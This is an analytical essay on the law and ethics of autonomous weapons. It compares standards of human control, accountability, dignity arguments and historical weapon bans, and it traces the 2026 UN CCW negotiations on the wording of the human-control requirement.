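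An army also has to decide whether the weapon should strike unless the operator objects, or only if the operator approves, because the operator may not answer. Under the first rule, an enemy who jams the link removes the protection for civilians without saving the target. Under the second, jamming prevents the strike, which saves the target and any civilians beside it. An army that expects heavy jamming therefore has a military reason to let weapons strike unless someone objects, even though jamming makes its operators least able to do so.

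## Whether autonomous weapons should meet a higher standard than other weapons

Gunners often fire at places they cannot see and cannot call a shell back once it is fired, yet hardly anyone wants to ban artillery for that reason. Anyone who expects the user of an autonomous weapon to have more awareness of the target or more power to abort has to explain why the standard should be higher than it is for artillery.

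A higher standard for autonomous weapons could apply to results, control or law. A higher standard for results would require a machine to hit the wrong target less often than a soldier does. One for control would require the machine's user to know more than a gunner knows, or to have more power to stop an attack. A higher legal standard would add new rules, which an army could break while obeying all the existing ones. An argument for one of these standards may not support the others. For example, a weapon that hit the wrong vehicle half as often as a tank crew would meet the higher standard for results even if its user did not know which vehicle it was about to hit.

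### The case for equal treatment

Most of the law of war governs attacks, whatever weapon the attacker uses. Cook (2019), in *Taming Killer Robots*, summarises a 2014 analysis of autonomous weapons by the legal scholars Kenneth Anderson, Daniel Reisner and Matthew Waxman. They held that a weapon is unlawful in itself only if using it as intended would break the law, for instance because nobody can contain its effects, as with some nerve agents. By this test, autonomy alone does not make a weapon unlawful. The same weapon may be lawful to use in a desert and unlawful to use in a city, and the commander who decides where to use it is responsible for that choice.

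Schmitt and Thurnher, writing from the US Naval War College, defended the same position in *Out of the Loop* (2013), arguing that "more may not be asked of autonomous weapon systems than of human-operated systems" (quoted in Cook). They were describing existing law, so their claim leaves open whether states should change it.

The US government has opposed such a change. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, told a conference in 2019 that there is "nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system". Ney valued human control as a means of sparing civilians, and warned against new principles that would stigmatise technology that might spare more of them. In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), Jensen quotes Ney with approval and argues that Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires an analysis before each attack but does not require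 a human to perform it. In *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error)* (2020), Jensen adds that states have reached no consensus on whether the law requires a human decision, and concludes that it currently does not.

That conclusion is premature. Disagreement among states shows that they have not accepted a specific rule about machines, but it doesn't settle whether a machine can be one of "those who plan or decide upon an attack", whom Article 57 addresses. The drafting history doesn't help much. The Swiss delegation complained that the wording might burden junior officers with decisions that belonged to their superiors, and the statements Jensen quotes are about which ranks the duty covered.

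Jensen does not favor strictly equal treatment, and thinks the legal standard for weapons that use AI should be the "best application possible" of the law rather than the "best application humanly possible". If machines became better than soldiers at telling fighters from civilians, this standard would hold the machines to those better results, and might make it hard to justify sending soldiers instead.

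The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that machines could do better than humans. As Schieman summarises the case in the journal *Existenz*, a robot would not feel fear, anger or frustration, and engineers could program it to be more cautious about harming bystanders. It could also process more sensor data as events unfolded, and would not have some of the biases that distort human judgement. Proponents still make this argument, according to Shany's *Programmed to Obey* (2025).

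Heller (2023) argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that critics compare autonomous weapons with an imaginary soldier who perceives accurately, reasons calmly and reliably does what he or she intended. The conduct of the USS Vincennes crew and of the strike cell that followed an aid worker through Kabul is good evidence for his argument.

Human targeting errors are not evidence that a machine would have done better. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, points out that statistics on such errors are lacking. States have also not agreed what error rate would make an autonomous weapon indiscriminate, whether 50 percent, 70 percent or some other figure. Bo also thinks it is a mistake to compare humans against machines, because most armies plan to combine them. A programmer's assumptions then affect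 what the machine recommends, and the recommendation affects what the officer decides.

Without this baseline, neither proponents nor critics can show whether machines would hit fewer or more civilians. Armies can at least compare people and software on narrow tasks, as the Pentagon did with Maven. Bo would object that recognising an object is only part of judging whether an attack on it is lawful.

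Schmitt and Thurnher warn that a ban could deprive armies of weapons that would harm fewer civilians than the ones they have. That would be a serious loss, but a rule short of a ban might avoid most of it. Better sensors and recognition software make a weapon more accurate whether it fires on its own or shows its operator what it has found and waits for approval. Requiring approval would lead to more civilian deaths mainly where waiting is impossible or where the operator makes the decision worse. Cook finds that full autonomy has a distinct advantage against very fast attacks or mass attacks, and when communications fail. Outside those situations, an army could usually have both better software and a human check.

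### Limits set before launch

Wood (2026) argues in *Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems* that people can control a weapon they are no longer watching. Wood's first example is an office thermostat. Someone who sets it to 72°F controls the temperature, although the thermostat turns the heating on and off by itself. If the room is too cold for a visiting colleague with a medical condition, the person who set the thermostat still has control of it but forgot to consider the colleague.

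In Wood's terms, an autonomous weapon "extends" its user's will if the user understands it well enough to foresee roughly what it will do and limits its use accordingly. Wood describes a weapon that recognises tanks by radar, sound and ground vibrations but cannot distinguish them from bulldozers. A competent user keeps it away from building sites, or sends it over farmland only at night, when the farmers are at home. The user can also require several sensors to agree before it fires. With these limits, every tank it destroys in the chosen area is one the user wanted destroyed.

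An autonomous weapon may still hit a bulldozer. Wood compares its user to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that civilians could be inside. The soldier controls the grenade without controlling everything that follows, and Wood thinks the same is true of someone who deploys the weapon.

Wood therefore calls some versions of meaningful human control a "ban in disguise", particularly those that require direct control over each attack. Read strictly, such a rule would outlaw automatic missile defences and perhaps any munition that scatters several warheads over an area.

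This account is persuasive about responsibility, because it gives a commander no excuse for blaming the weapon. But it requires very little for control. Wood holds that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air still has meaningful control over it, and is using it dangerously and criminally. The ICRC, which wants to prohibit weapons that amount to "blind firing", would also condemn the shooter, so the disagreement is partly about the word "control". It still matters to anyone drafting a treaty, because if even blind firing counts as controlled, requiring control would add little, and civilians would depend on the rules about distinction and precautions.

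The grenade also differs from the tank-hunting weapon because the soldier knows that people are shooting from that building at that moment, while someone who sends a weapon to search a grid square may not know whether the square contains any tanks, or what is parked beside them. Wood accepts that precautions must become more extensive as the distance and time between launch and impact grow, and excludes weapons that keep learning after launch. Wood also assumes that armies act in good faith, because rules are pointless for those that do not. Most problems probably fall between good and bad faith, with honest commanders who are in a hurry and want the weapon to search a larger area.

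Wood is more worried about software that recommends targets than about autonomous weapons. The user of an autonomous weapon has to think about its possible targets before launch, whereas automation bias can lead an analyst to adopt a program's recommendation, which Wood calls "offloading" the will. If that is right, a strict rule for autonomous weapons alone could push armies towards software-generated target lists that officers approve without question.

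### Who chose the target, and who answers for it

The best reason to demand more from the user of a searching weapon is that they don't choose the particular object it strikes. Defenders of equal treatment reply that a gunner shelling a wood doesn't choose individual soldiers either. But the gunner does choose the wood, and somebody has a reason to think the enemy is in it. As in the example of the six radars, the user of an autonomous weapon needs a comparable reason for every place it might strike.

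Tighter limits on autonomous weapons look less like a special burden when compared with the care required of an artillery officer. Suppose the officer must know what is at a crossroads before shelling it. The user of an autonomous weapon that could strike any of 40 crossroads must know what is at all 40 to have the same assurance about the one it hits. The user can meet this requirement by finding out more or by reducing the area the weapon can strike. Either way, the standard of care for each strike is the same as the officer's, although the user has much more work to do.

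Responsibility is a weaker reason for tighter control. Heller accepts that nobody may be criminally responsible when an autonomous weapon malfunctions and kills civilians, but points out that the same is true of a cruise missile. A soldier who honestly mistakes a vehicle for an enemy tank and attacks it has not committed a war crime either. Heller concludes that the accountability gap for autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the one armies already have. The existing gap is large, since the American commander did not treat even the Kunduz attack as a war crime.

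Bo agrees that this gap already exists but rejects it as a benchmark. Officers may each blame the information they received from someone else, and machines add more stages at which this can happen. As of 2025, nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or AI-enabled targeting. Bo expects courts would have to rely less on whether someone intended to hit civilians and more on whether that person knowingly took the risk. Prosecutors might also have to consider programmers and the officials who approved the weapon.

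Liability for knowingly taking a risk would fit Wood's bulldozer example well. The user knew that the weapon might mistake the bulldozer for a tank, and a court could ask whether it was reasonable to send the weapon there at that hour. This kind of liability doesn't require anyone to watch the weapon in flight, so the worry about responsibility is mainly a reason for better liability rules and record-keeping.

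Requiring a person in every engagement could even make the problem worse. Bo cites research on aviation accidents in which pilots took the blame after automated systems had taken over much of the flying. An operator who has ten seconds to approve a strike could likewise be blamed for mistakes that the designers and planners made.

### One hundred soldiers and one hundred machines

Soldiers are unpredictable, as Heller says, but they tend to go wrong at different times and for different reasons, while copies of one program can all go wrong together.

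As an example with invented numbers, suppose an army has to make 100 attacks and can use either 100 soldiers or 100 identical machines. Each soldier has a 2 percent chance of hitting the wrong target, independently of the others. The machines have a 1 percent chance of sharing a fault that makes every one of them hit the wrong target, and otherwise they make no mistakes.

| | 100 soldiers | 100 machines | Favours |
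|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given attack goes wrong | 2% | 1% | Machines |
| Average number of wrong attacks | 2 | 1 | Machines |
| Chance of no wrong attacks at all | 13% | 99% | Machines |
| Chance of ten or more wrong attacks | 0.003% | 1% | Soldiers |
| Chance of 100 wrong attacks | Practically zero | 1% | Soldiers |

Anyone who judges by average results would send the machines, and so would a commander who considered one attack at a time, because any single attack by a machine is half as likely to go wrong. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions mostly apply to one attack at a time, so a lawyer who applied them separately to each of the 100 attacks could easily miss the fault the machines share.

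Someone who mainly wanted to avoid disasters would send the soldiers, who would make ten or more mistakes in only about one in 29,000 such operations, compared with one in 100 for the machines. The choice depends on whether 100 wrongful strikes in one night are worse than the same number spread over 50 operations. The harm to each victim is the same, but a mass strike could destroy a whole town or start a war before anyone could correct the fault, whereas an army has a chance to learn from scattered mistakes.

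Cook illustrates the danger with Wall Street's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 percent within minutes. According to the American securities regulator, an automated program completed a sale in 20 minutes that would normally have taken hours, and other firms' programs reacted to it. Other investigators blamed a trader in London. Autonomous weapons on opposing sides could react to one another similarly, and no army could test its weapons beforehand against the enemy's actual software.

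The example is biased against machines in one respect, because soldiers also share mistakes. If a false intelligence report had a 1 percent chance of misleading all 100 soldiers, their average number of wrong attacks would rise to about 3, and they would have the same 1 percent chance of a complete disaster. At Minab, old data about the school could have misled any crew that received it. Machines relying on the same report would face that risk in addition to their own.

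An army can also limit the shared risk by sending machines in batches. If it sends ten, checks what they hit and only then sends the next ten, it can stop after the first batch if something is wrong. As long as somebody does check, the average number of wrong attacks falls from 1 to 0.1 and the worst case from 100 to 10. This is a stronger argument for capping the number of strikes between inspections than for requiring a person to watch every strike. It would also justify the same cap for missiles that share guidance software, even if people had picked all the targets.

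### Whether a machine's decision offends dignity

The objection from human dignity applies even to a machine that never hits the wrong person. In a passage that Heller quotes, Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote that a machine "cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision whether to use force" and that a human being should decide afresh in each case. The philosopher Robert Sparrow likewise argues that autonomous weapons violate "the requirement of respect for the humanity of our enemies".

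Heller replies that Heyns treats the machine as if it were a soldier. Heller argues that a weapon only carries out rules that people gave it, so the people who decided what it would target made the decision to kill. Heller also thinks the objection depends on a romantic picture of war in which soldiers face the people they kill, whereas an artillery crew shelling a trench does not consider the life of each man in it.

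This refutes the claim that no human decided anything. It does not fully meet Heyns's demand, because choosing a type of target last week is different from deciding about this person now. Shelling the trench does not meet the demand either. Anyone who objects on grounds of dignity therefore has to object to much ordinary warfare as well, or explain why targeting by sensor reading is worse than targeting by map reference. One possible explanation is that the gunners are at least responding to a report about the people in that trench today.

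Dignity matters less when a weapon attacks an uncrewed radar or an incoming missile. The dignity argument therefore supports a ban on autonomous weapons that target people better than it supports a stricter standard for every autonomous weapon. The ICRC and ICRAC both want such a ban.

Other critics think that a soldier might show mercy and a machine could not. Heller replies that compassion has no bearing on whether an attack is lawful, and that fear and anger in combat do far more harm than compassion prevents. The second claim may be true, but it is hard to measure because armies don't usually record when soldiers decide not to shoot someone. On Scharre's account, the sniper team that spared the girl with the goats could lawfully have shot her. Mercy can protect people whom the law allows soldiers to kill, and an army that replaced its soldiers with machines that followed the law perfectly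 would lose that protection.

### Caution and feasible precautions

In 2013, Schmitt and Thurnher thought it too early to ban autonomous weapons because none had "even left the drawing board". Their argument overlooked the Harpy and has since become weaker. By 2023, Heller could list Libya, Syria, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine as places where forces had used weapons with a fully autonomous mode, though it was unclear whether the drones in Ukraine had operated in that mode.

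In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer (2021) argues that states should adopt a binding obligation to keep meaningful human control, because the strategic and ethical risks of unrestricted autonomy outweigh its military benefits. Cook does not think existing law forbids autonomous weapons, but agrees that it is not enough. Cook's reasons include the speed of these weapons, coding errors, hacking, and the difficulty of predicting how complex software will behave. Cook proposes an extra test for every autonomous weapon, with three factors: time, geography and discernment.

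An army would find it hard to remove the uncertainty about a rare shared fault by testing. To be 95 percent confident that the fault occurs in fewer than one operation in 100, testers would need 299 independent trials without seeing it. Running 100 identical machines side by side counts as only one trial, because either all of them have the fault or none do. The trials also have to resemble the war because, as Bo notes, an accuracy rate comes from a sample of data and may not hold in new circumstances.

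If a new weapon would halve the number of wrongful strikes, each year spent testing it before it is used would also lead to avoidable deaths. That is a good reason to use it first where a mistake would do little damage, such as against warships far from shipping lanes, and to widen its use as evidence accumulates.

Heller thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that leaders will find it easier to start a war if machines replace soldiers and also kill fewer civilians. This objection grows stronger as the weapons improve, but Heller points out that most weapons developed over the past century also made it easier to start a war. Closer supervision of each strike would not reduce this effect.

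Which precautions are feasible depends on the equipment available, so users of autonomous weapons may have to do more than other soldiers even if states never agree on a new rule. The user of a loitering munition can often look at the target through the munition's camera, and may break the existing rule by not bothering to look. A gunner in 1916 could obey the same rule without looking at the target this way, because shells had no cameras.

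Feasibility can also favour autonomous weapons. As Cook quotes them, Schmitt and Thurnher regard it as unlawful to use a weapon if another available one would achieve a similar advantage with less risk to civilians. An army whose autonomous weapon reliably did less harm than its artillery might therefore have to use the autonomous weapon. The law would still treat both weapons equally, but the gunners would have to justify using artillery.

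### Mines, cluster munitions and submarines

Horowitz and Scharre reject any standard of human control that would rule out weapons in uncontroversial use, even the sling. But armies can use a weapon for decades before most states decide that its users don't control it well enough. In 1960, for example, a list of accepted weapons would have included anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area.

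*Navigating the Minefield*, a US Army War College paper (Bell, 2025), describes how armies came to rely on mines because they were cheap, simple and effective at blocking an enemy's movement. Planners concentrated on the battle and did not foresee the harm mines would do to farmers years later. Bell counts 164 states that have adopted the Ottawa Treaty, the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. Most states also joined a 2008 treaty against cluster munitions, largely because many of the small bombs fail to explode on impact and kill people after the war.

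The bans on mines and cluster munitions show that long use of a weapon does not prove it is adequately controlled. But states banned those weapons after seeing many years of injuries, and there is much less evidence on autonomous weapons, so the bans do not show that autonomous weapons are inadequately controlled. A weapon that switches itself off after 20 minutes also lacks the feature that made mines so terrible, their ability to injure people long after they were laid.

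The cluster munitions treaty is a difficult precedent for anyone who objects to autonomy itself. It exempts weapons whose submunitions each find their own target, although these are more autonomous than the ordinary cluster munitions it bans. The negotiators evidently cared more about how wide an area the weapons harmed and the unexploded bombs they left than about who or what selected the target.

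The bans also don't bind some of the most important armies, since the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty. Schmitt and Thurnher attribute the American refusal to join either treaty partly to debates that had strayed from the law and from military reality. Even a justified ban can fail to hold once a government feels seriously threatened. In 2025, five states that border Russia (Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) gave notice that they were leaving the mine ban, and Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty as well.

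The history of submarines shows the risk of the opposite policy, applying an old standard to a new weapon. Under the "cruiser rules", a warship had to stop a merchant ship, search it and see to the crew's safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this was vulnerable and lost the advantage of surprise. In February 1915 Germany began sinking merchant ships around Britain without warning, and that May a submarine sank the liner Lusitania, killing more than 1,100 civilians. Bell recounts that states tried to restore the rules through treaties in 1922 and 1930, and that the United States then waged an unrestricted submarine campaign against Japan in the Second World War.

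Formally holding submarines to the same rules as surface ships protected few people, because a crew that obeyed the rules gave up most of what made the submarine useful. A requirement for a live radio link could fail in the same way if heavy jamming made the armies that obeyed it lose, which is another reason to prefer limits on area and duration.

### How much error people accept from machines

Public opinion has some standing in this debate because of the Martens Clause, a provision of the law of war. In cases that treaties do not cover, the clause leaves people under the protection of "the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience", as Bell quotes it. Human Rights Watch has argued that autonomous weapons might violate the clause. If most people would not tolerate a machine making mistakes that they forgive in a soldier, that could count as evidence of public conscience,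 though lawyers would disagree about how much weight to give it.

There is little direct evidence. Bo reports that studies of medical errors have found less tolerance for mistakes by AI than for mistakes by humans, but gives no figures and cites no comparable survey about weapons. Medicine is also an imperfect guide, because a patient may benefit from the machine and can often ask for a human doctor instead. Civilians near a military target have no such choice, and an opinion poll in the attacking country would not include them.

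People can have good reasons to demand fewer errors from a machine than from a soldier. They may suspect that its mistakes will come all at once, as in the example of the 100 machines, or that nobody will be held responsible for them. An army could respond with caps on the number of strikes and clear rules about liability. But if people simply find a death caused by a machine more disturbing, a stricter limit on errors can result in more attacks on the wrong target. With the invented error rates used above, soldiers would hit the wrong target in 20 of every 1,000 attacks, and machines in 10 on average. A public that accepted a 2 percent error rate from soldiers but insisted on 0.5 percent from machines would keep using soldiers, and on average ten more attacks in every 1,000 would hit the wrong target.

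## How states have tried to write a standard they can all accept

The CCW decides by consensus, so any state in it can block a text. Its expert group still agreed on a set of "elements" for a possible instrument on autonomous weapons, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries accepted the text. The group's report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, is dated 4 September 2026, but Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. A United Nations transcript records the chair suggesting on the evening of 4 September that delegates "stop the clock".

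The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had introduced a draft called the "rolling text" in 2024 and kept revising it. Its central phrase changed several times:

| Version | How it described the human role |
|---|---|
| Draft of December 2025 | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" |
| Draft report of July 2026 | Human judgment and control, which does not imply constant direct control |
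| Chair's suggestions, debated on 1 September 2026 | Control and human judgment, with people exercising the control directly or indirectly |
| Report adopted on 4 September 2026, as the chair summarised it | Control and human judgment, required for compliance with the law applicable in armed conflict |

With each change, some governments gave up something they wanted. According to a machine-made transcript of the 1 September debate in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Sweden recalled years of broad support for "meaningful human control". For Sweden and many others, the phrase "context-appropriate" was already a compromise. The session's programme, published by the UN disarmament office UNODA, listed a side event on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

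The term "context-appropriate" left open when people must exercise control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, delegates considered whether it meant that control could sometimes be indirect, for instance before the weapon selects its target. The United States objected to the term but was willing to list the factors that people should take into account.

Governments argued at length about moving the word "human" from "control" to "judgment". The United States said that the group had never agreed on "human control", and that automated measures had put human judgments into effect for decades. Pakistan replied that control measures are always taken by people, because people set the area, the duration and the target profile. It feared that "control" without "human" would suggest a machine controlling itself. Greece accepted the change because the position of "human"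 matters less if the next sentence makes clear that human beings exercise the control.

### What the December draft asked for

The December draft was closer to the standard of control over effects than to ICRAC's conditions. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. It also recommended limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements. States had agreed to this only provisionally, on the understanding that no part was final until the whole text was agreed.

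The draft's provisions on awareness mostly concerned knowledge of the weapon. Under the draft, operators and commanders should understand the weapon's capabilities and limitations, and the people responsible for its use should be able to anticipate its effects. The draft did not expressly require anyone to know what was in the target area when the weapon struck, though anticipating its effects would require some knowledge of the surroundings.

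The draft set no minimum time for deliberation. ICRAC wants people to have that time largely because of automation bias. The draft recommended measures against this bias but did not specify any.

On the power to abort, it recommended that people be able to deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that the weapon destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "or", a munition that nobody can recall would satisfy this clause if it destroyed itself after an hour.

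### Which weapons the text covers

Governments also disagreed about which weapons the text should describe. SIPRI reported that most states wanted to delete the word "lethal" in 2025, while China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the few that insisted on keeping it. In September, Belgium worried that adding "with lethal force" to the description would exclude cyber and less-than-lethal weapons. Japan and others replied that a separate clause already covered weapons used without causing any deaths.

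A harder problem was how to exclude weapons whose target a person has already chosen. In den Bosch proposed leaving out a system when the people planning or carrying out the attack had determined the specific target or group of targets. Norway said it would count a convoy of tanks moving down a particular road as a specific group, but not three enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield.

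Brazil wanted the exclusion to apply only if people had determined the circumstances of the engagement as well as the target. Otherwise, it argued, a government could exempt a weapon by naming a target, even if the operators knew nothing about the circumstances in which it would strike. Israel answered that a person has already made the critical judgment by choosing the target. Singapore pointed out that people can anticipate the circumstances of a future strike but cannot determine them.

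Before the adoption, in den Bosch put on record his understanding that whether a system fits the description depends on what it can do, whatever its designers intended. A manufacturer therefore cannot take a munition outside the description by advertising it mainly for supervised use. A category of objects is not a specific group if the system itself picks the objects within it. Someone who sends a munition to find "tanks" in a square is thus using an autonomous weapon, while someone who has picked out a particular column is not.

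### Ireland's proposal

The chair's September suggestions allowed people to control a weapon indirectly, provided they determined that using it would comply with the law of war, given the attack's expected effects. Ireland feared that a single decision before activation could then substitute for human judgment indefinitely. The longer a weapon operates, the less that decision reflects the situation in which it strikes.

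Ireland proposed a different rule that would let people exercise control directly or indirectly, and would state that constant direct control was not required. But people would have to judge whether the weapon's effects would be lawful in the circumstances of its use, and "retain the capacity to give effect" to that judgment throughout the weapon's operation. Ireland maintained that existing military practice already met this standard.

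Singapore doubted that armed forces could apply the proposed standard. According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session, it gave the example of an air-defence system facing threats that arrive within seconds, too fast for a person to intervene meaningfully. Singapore also thought the words "throughout the operation" implied constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy. Finland added that every weapon has a point after which nobody can abort the attack.

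Norway supported an amended version of Ireland's text and did not read it as requiring constant control. It took the text to mean that when the law requires a judgment, people must be able to apply that judgment to the system at that time. Norway thought a decision before activation would sometimes be enough, but not always, because the duty of constant care in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires people to reassess an attack as circumstances change.

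Norway's reading largely answers Singapore's example. A ship's officers can decide days in advance what their system may fire at, and if the law requires no new judgment in the last ten seconds, they don't need the power to act on one. But this reading is not the most natural meaning of "throughout the operation". Finland suggested deleting those words, which would have removed the part that addressed Ireland's worry about a weapon searching for hours after one decision.

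Another solution would require that people be able to stop a weapon until it begins its final approach to each target. This would allow for Finland's point of no return, since nobody would have to recall a munition in the last seconds of its dive. An air-defence system would comply if its crew could switch it off between shots, but a munition that searched for three hours without a working link would violate the requirement.

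Finland also argued that a weapon's onboard intelligence could abort an attack when a person no longer could. Like Germany's idea of a weapon that deactivates itself, this helps only with problems the software can detect.

Pakistan supported Ireland and distinguished between acting with care and being able to act. Suppose a commander studies an area thoroughly and launches a munition that nobody can contact. An hour later, refugees stop beside one of its possible targets. The commander may have taken every reasonable precaution before launch but can do nothing about the refugees. This would comply with a rule that requires only care, but if the rule requires the ability to act, the army should have used a different weapon or a shorter search.

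Israel objected to both Ireland's text and the chair's weaker one. It feared that the words "provided they determine" might require a person to make a determination each time a weapon was used, and argued that people could exercise judgment through measures taken beforehand. It proposed requiring only that the weapon's use comply with the law of war. The United States accepted that people must make certain judgments in good faith, but denied that existing law requires a specific determination that an attack is lawful.

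Israel's wording also has a weakness, because the law judges proportionality by what an attacker could expect beforehand. Singapore made a similar point when it asked to keep the word "anticipated". Somebody must therefore have formed an expectation about the attack. A commander who launched a weapon knowing nothing about the area would not have complied with the law just because the weapon happened to hit only tanks.

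Sri Lanka came closest to ICRAC's position. It called "indirect" control a legal loophole and argued that machines should not operate without continuous oversight, but was willing to consider a compromise. The ICRC disagreed about indirect control, since it asks people to control a weapon's effects and not necessarily the weapon itself. It found that idea in both the chair's text and Ireland's.

### Duties or a list of options

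States also disagreed about whether they must take all the measures that would put control into practice or may choose among them. Ireland wanted the list to be mandatory and warned that otherwise the text would only restate the law of war. South Korea, Australia, Canada and Israel saw the measures as examples whose use depended on the circumstances. The ICRC replied that the measures were already a minimum, since they set no maximum area or duration.

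The United States would have preferred a longer list of options, but named three measures that it considered always necessary: using the weapon within a responsible chain of command, assessing its anticipated effects, and limiting harm to civilians. The chair's draft said that those responsible "can" limit the weapon's effects, which the ICRC understood to mean that they must be able to but need not always do so. The United States objected that the law requires people to actually limit the effects where necessary.

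Its requirement for the power to abort was weaker. It proposed that armies take all feasible steps to call off or divert an attack, or to monitor the weapon and intervene. This would add ICRAC's third demand to the text but let an army argue that it could not feasibly interrupt a weapon that had no data link. As with Article 57, much would then depend on whether the army should have chosen a weapon with one.

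In den Bosch also suggested dropping the limit on the number of engagements. Türkiye welcomed this, saying that a fixed number makes little sense when several platforms attack together. Italy argued that such a limit would not control anything and might encourage armies to acquire more weapons. Norway wanted to keep the limit as a practical way to make a person reauthorise the system after a certain number of strikes, and Ireland saw it as one of the few concrete limits in the text on how long a human decision remained valid.

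Italy's objection applies mainly to a limit on each weapon. If each munition could strike twice, an army could launch 50 and make 100 attacks without a pause. A limit on the whole operation would avoid this and give someone a chance to notice a software fault that all 50 munitions shared. Delegates who thought "scale of operation" already covered the number of engagements could have accepted such a limit in principle, but the phrase doesn't set a number at which a commander has to stop.

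### What the group adopted

On 3 September, in den Bosch circulated another draft, from which he had removed a paragraph on manufacturing and stockpiling. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. According to the United Nations transcript, Switzerland called the remaining text a "minimum substantive basis" for moving forward and warned against further deletions.

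Human Rights Watch describes the final report as "significantly watered down", and blames states including Russia and the United States. It says the adopted text no longer mentions the design and development of autonomous weapons, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The last four terms were not in the December draft but were added in 2026, and Human Rights Watch asked delegates on 1 September to keep them.

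Human Rights Watch also writes that the text now refers only to the law of war instead of international law as a whole, which may overstate the change. When in den Bosch presented the report the following week, he described compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". The United States had proposed that phrase, and Norway thought it would include human rights law where it applies. His presentation appears in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, which is also a machine-made transcript.

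The chair's summary describes a requirement that people be able to understand an autonomous weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. He had explained on 3 September that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the text requires only that it be possible. An army could give an officer a weapon that is understandable in principle but that the officer doesn't understand, unless another rule, such as a duty to train operators, prevents this. The summary mentions no duty to have full awareness of the target area.

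Neither the chair nor Human Rights Watch mentions a minimum time to deliberate. The summary says the report specifies how people exercise control and human judgment, but the summary does not say when they must do so. Hours before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control did not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. No other state had to accept this interpretation for the report to pass, but a government that wants its officers to finish deliberating before launch can cite it.

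The summary's only reference to the power to abort is the phrase "relevant measures" of control. It omits Ireland's demand that people remain able to act throughout the operation. Türkiye understood the clause on mission parameters to allow a weapon to protect itself and navigate within limits a person had authorised earlier. ICRAC would want to know whether a person could still call off the strike, which advance authorisation does not guarantee.

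The loss of "ethical considerations" also affects ICRAC's demand for deliberation, because ICRAC wants people to ask whether an attack is appropriate as well as lawful. Officers can still ask that, but a text concerned only with legal compliance gives them no reason to refrain from a lawful attack, such as shooting the girl with the goats in Afghanistan.

### Two more years of talks

The adopted report left its own legal force open. It recommended that a CCW Review Conference in November endorse the elements "without prejudging" the nature of any instrument and decide by consensus how to continue. Austria said the outcome was well below its expectations but argued that the agreed elements should now become the basis for negotiations. Russia welcomed the report, saw no need for new restrictions or prohibitions, and said states should decide the forms and methods of human control for themselves.

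Proposals for a more definite mandate followed in October. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that seven states had called for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee, then proposed 15 days in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

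The Review Conference ended on 21 November with less than either proposal called for. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The conference gave the expert group a mandate to "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will not decide whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework until the group finishes drafting it.

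Switzerland, which presided, called the compromise a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but because decisions required consensus, that majority could not adopt a mandate alone. Leaving the legal form open also makes drafting harder, because a government may accept a strict sentence in a voluntary framework that it would reject in a treaty.

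### Crootof's case for a vague standard with a floor

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued in *A Meaningful Floor for “Meaningful Human Control”* (2016) that an imprecise standard can be useful because governments that disagree about details can still support it, and its meaning can develop along with the technology. But she thought the standard needs minimum content, or a "floor", which she found in the existing law of war. In her view, no interpretation of meaningful human control should weaken the protection civilians already have.

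The negotiations support part of this argument. States that disagreed about nearly every measure still agreed that complying with the law requires some form of control and human judgment. Ukraine defended the lack of precise definitions as possibly a deliberate strategy, but warned that some actors could exploit it.

But vagueness also made agreement harder. Even when a vague phrase attracts people who hope it means different things, it can lose the support of governments that fear how others will interpret it. The United States said it needed a shared understanding of "control" and "judgment" because the terms had no established legal status. Israel objected to "human judgment and control" because readers might take it to mean continuous control, though other readings were possible. The phrase the group adopted did not include the word "meaningful".

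The legal minimum is also uncertain. In September, governments were arguing about what existing law requires after activation, so telling them to follow it would not have settled whether Norway or Israel was right. States also have different obligations. Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, stated before the adoption that the report's "must" provisions applied to each state only to the extent of its own obligations.

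Suppose two governments buy the same munition, which searches for three hours and has no data link. One decides that the duty of constant care forbids using it near a road that refugees might take, while the other decides that a careful assessment before launch is enough. Each could claim to exercise control and human judgment in compliance with the law, and they could not use Crootof's floor to settle which of them was wrong unless they agreed on what the law requires.

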